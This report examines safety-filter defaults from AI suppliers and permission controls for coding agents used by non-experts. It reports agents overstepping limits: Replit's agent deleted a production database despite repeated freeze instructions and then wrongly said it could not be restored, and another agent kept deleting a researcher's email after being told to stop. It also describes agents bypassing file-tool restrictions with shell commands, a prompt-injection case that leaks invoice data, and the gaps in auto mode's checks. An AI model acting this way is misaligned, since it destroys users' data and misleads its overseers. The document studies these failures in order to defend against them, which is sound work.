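Deployers who leave the safety settings unchanged get different protection from different suppliers. In Google's developer interface, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Other protections always stay on, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, turns on filters for harms such as hate and violence by default. These filters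 block content of medium severity or above in both users' messages and the model's answers.

Microsoft also requires approval to turn its main filters partly or fully off, though any customer can change the thresholds, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. The filters apply by default, like the restriction in PyTorch's loader, but a user can remove PyTorch's restriction by changing one word.

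Google cites "the model's inherent safety" as its reason for leaving the filters off by default. It means that the model's own training already covers most uses. This is reasonable for an unmodified model, because an extra filter would wrongly block some content and might catch little that is harmful. The argument is much weaker for a model that a deployer has fine-tuned, because fine-tuning may have damaged that training. A supplier could switch the filters on automatically for fine-tuned models and leave them off for the rest.

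Defaults can also change without any action by the deployer. An earlier version of Google's page gave "Block none" as the default for newer stable models and "Block some" for the others. A deployer who had never changed the settings would have lost the filter when moving from an older model to a newer one. Microsoft's filters for copyrighted text and for attempts to get around safeguards were off by default in *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* and are on by default in the later version. It is safer to specify every setting, even when it matches the default, so that a change to the supplier's defaults has no effect.

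Turning off a filter can leave the deployer with no record of what it would have blocked. Google Cloud's "off" setting, for example, returns no scores. A cautious deployer could first collect scores without blocking anything, then review a month of borderline messages before choosing a threshold.

It is unclear how many deployers ever open these settings. Google and Microsoft could count how many customers keep the defaults, loosen them or ask for filters to be removed, but they don't report these figures in their documentation. Experience with PyTorch's loader suggests that some people switch off a protection when it interferes with legitimate work. They would have good reason to switch off a filter that wrongly blocks 11 messages for each harmful one it stops.

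## Permission settings for AI agents run by non-experts

If a clinic manager asks a chatbot how to free up disk space, the answer may be bad advice, but the files are safe until somebody follows it. An agent can run commands itself, so it might delete the patients' scans before the manager has read anything.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

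Among sessions that produced code, 29% of those run by people outside software jobs ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. Non-experts can therefore get working results from an agent nearly as often, but the study did not measure whether the agent damaged anything along the way.

### Five protections against one command

Suppose the manager asks an agent to tidy up the folder for the clinic's newsletter, and the agent produces this command:

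`rm -r ~/Documents/scans-old`

It would permanently delete a folder of patients' scans that has nothing to do with the newsletter. Five protections could prevent this or limit the damage:

1. **Tools.** An agent can act only through the tools that its software provides. If it can edit documents but not run commands, it can't run this one.
2. **Rules.** The software compares the command with lists of what to allow, what to forbid and what to ask about.
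3. **Confirmation.** If a rule requires it, the manager sees the command and approves or rejects it.
4. **Sandbox.** The operating system limits what the command can reach. The sandbox in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* lets commands change files in the project folder but nowhere else, and connect only to approved websites. The deletion would fail because the scans are outside the newsletter folder.
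5. **Undo.** The manager restores the scans from a backup that the agent could not reach.

Confirmation is the only permission setting that requires the manager to understand the command when asked to approve it. The others work without the manager's attention if somebody has set them up properly.

Permission rules usually match the text of a command rather than its effect, so they block less than they appear to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. It found that a rule against `rm` doesn't stop a short Python program that deletes the same files. In 77 of the reports, the product restricted the agent's built-in file tools, but the agent could get around the restriction by running an ordinary command.

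Products also differ in their defaults. Zhong and colleagues compared six of them:

| Product | Changing a project file | Using files outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Off |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Forbidden | Off |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Forbidden | Off |
| Codex | Allowed | Asks before reading, forbids changes | On, but can offer to rerun a failed command without it |
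| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | On, but can offer to rerun a failed command without it |
| OpenCode | Allowed | Asks | None |

The middle columns apply only to built-in file tools. If a clinic switched from Gemini CLI to Cursor, those tools would have access to files outside the project, even if no one changed a setting.

### The Replit database and two other incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025) calls Lemkin a software engineer, but SaaStr's own account presents the project as an example of building software without a developer. Replit also sought customers with no training. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the company promoted the story of an operations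 manager "with 0 coding skills".

The agent deleted the app's *production database* (the one with the live data), which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes and, by SaaStr's account, repeated this eleven times in capital letters, but no setting enforced the instruction. At the time, Replit used the same database for development and live data by default, which SaaStr says it had not expected.

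The agent then replied that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin nearly missed this option because he relied on the agent for information about it.

Separate databases would have prevented the loss, even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Within days, Replit's chief executive announced automatic database separation, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning-only mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't modify the original. This protects users who don't know what a production database is.

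The user still has to make some decisions. When the user publishes a new version of an app, Replit also updates the structure of the live database. It flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy and waits for approval. If the update renames a column, the user has to confirm that it is a rename, or the data in that column will be lost. A non-expert might not realise this. Replit's restriction also presumably doesn't cover databases from other companies, which an app can use instead.

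In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Cursor user switched off the protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The default protection would have helped, but it also blocked a reasonable task. Cursor could have lifted the protection for that task and then restored it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an incident involving an expert, an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. As with Lemkin's freeze and HistAI's rules for its pathology agent, the limit was only an instruction. In 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the user's instruction was no longer even in the text the model was working from, because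 the software had shortened the record of a long session.

Lemkin was lucky to recover the data. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm was reversible, it was permanent in 40% and easy to reverse in 31%. People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the share of all agent mistakes that cause permanent harm is probably much lower.

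### How carefully people check requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is more informative. The testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, an automatic check that uses a language model. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

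| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so human review of those commands would have added almost nothing.

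The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval seems to become automatic, although the people who click quickly may also be the ones who see the most requests. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they were professionals, and a clinic manager would probably find the commands harder to read.

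Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may reflect taste rather than danger. But a plan describes what the agent will do, which users mostly decide themselves, while a permission request is usually about how the agent will do it.

### When people without software training decide

Yan ran a controlled study with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or denied every action. Another group decided only on the actions that a language model had not already allowed. The remaining participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending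 money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| How the agent got permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant decided every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic check came first | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Participant set rules first | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

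The group that set rules in advance blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. They may have felt that their rules were already protecting them, though the study can't establish that. The difference between this group and the one with the automatic check is less certain.

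Some approvals during the simulated day were reasonable. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance it offered to buy. It is harder to explain why, of the 29 participants whose rules meant the agent asked for approval to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 17 agreed.

The automatic check made no serious mistake in this study. It referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A check that recognises every doubtful action still gives limited protection if the person who makes the decision tends to approve.

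A "never" rule avoids this problem, but the software has to recognise which tools the rule covers. Yan tested this separately on 120 tools, some of them deliberately difficult. The software failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

### Replacing the user's judgement with an automatic check

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the check handled an action when it was introduced in March:

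1. The software allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and those covered by the user's narrower rules.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later.
3. A language model checks everything else, including commands and web requests. It makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again more carefully.
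5. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves an action.

In one example, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. Auto mode is designed to block this.

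Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. That could be a particular problem for non-experts, who may give broad instructions like "fix whatever is wrong" because they don't know what the fix involves. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, though its experiment suggests that few people do.

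Results from real use were in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also sells the product. Its figures are about coding, so they provide little evidence about how well the same default works for someone who has an agent sort email.

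### Why people switch protections off

A sandbox can replace many permission requests, and in Anthropic's own use it cut them by 84%. The company also argues for setting fixed limits on file and network access rather than relying mainly on requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

But sandboxes also block useful work. Zhong and colleagues found that they sometimes stopped people from testing or building their own programs. Some products then offer to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users disable the sandbox altogether. The PyTorch users who set `weights_only=False` to load a file similarly turned off a protection that was blocking their work.

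A sandbox also gives only partial protection. According to Anthropic's documentation, the one built into Claude Code covers commands but not the agent's built-in file tools. A sandboxed agent can still damage files in the project folder and, if it has internet access, leak anything it can read. The sandbox won't protect patient records that the clinic keeps in the same folder as the newsletter.

Many people also turn off permission requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 5% of users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed every command. Another 43% had rules such as "allow any Python program", which allow nearly as much. Somebody who clicks "don't ask again" on a harmless Python program may not realise that this also allows later programs, which could delete all their files.

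People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust combined with active monitoring. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. We can't tell from usage data which explanation is right. Either way, interrupting an agent works only if the user recognises the mistake in time, which is harder for someone who can't read the commands.

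Strict defaults therefore stop protecting people who loosen them to get work done, and loose defaults rely on judgement that a non-expert may not have. The clinic could partly avoid these problems by giving the agent a copy of the newsletter folder and an account that can't open patient records. The agent could then work with few permission requests, so the manager would have less reason to loosen the settings.

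### Clearer requests and better undo

Permission requests could also be easier to judge. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that anything is wrong.

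The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved (of 120) | Harmless actions approved (of 120) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 | 110 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 | 108 | 23 seconds |
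| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 39 | 105 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 29 | 103 | 33 seconds |

The best version more than halved unsafe approvals, though it took twice as long to read as the short description. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further drop from 39 to 29 could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to pay attention than someone who sees one dangerous request a month.

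*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests show whether the user can reverse an action. For the clinic, "Permanently delete 3,200 patient scans. No backup exists." would be much easier to judge than `rm -r ~/Documents/scans-old`.

Better undo would reduce the number of permission requests. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and undo the changes if something went wrong. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. YoloFS is a research system for Linux, but a clinic manager can check a list of deleted files without knowing how the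 agent deleted them.

Undo can't recall a sent email or a leaked password, so the software still has to ask before actions that could cause either. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its developer interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions, and the manager might have time to read them.
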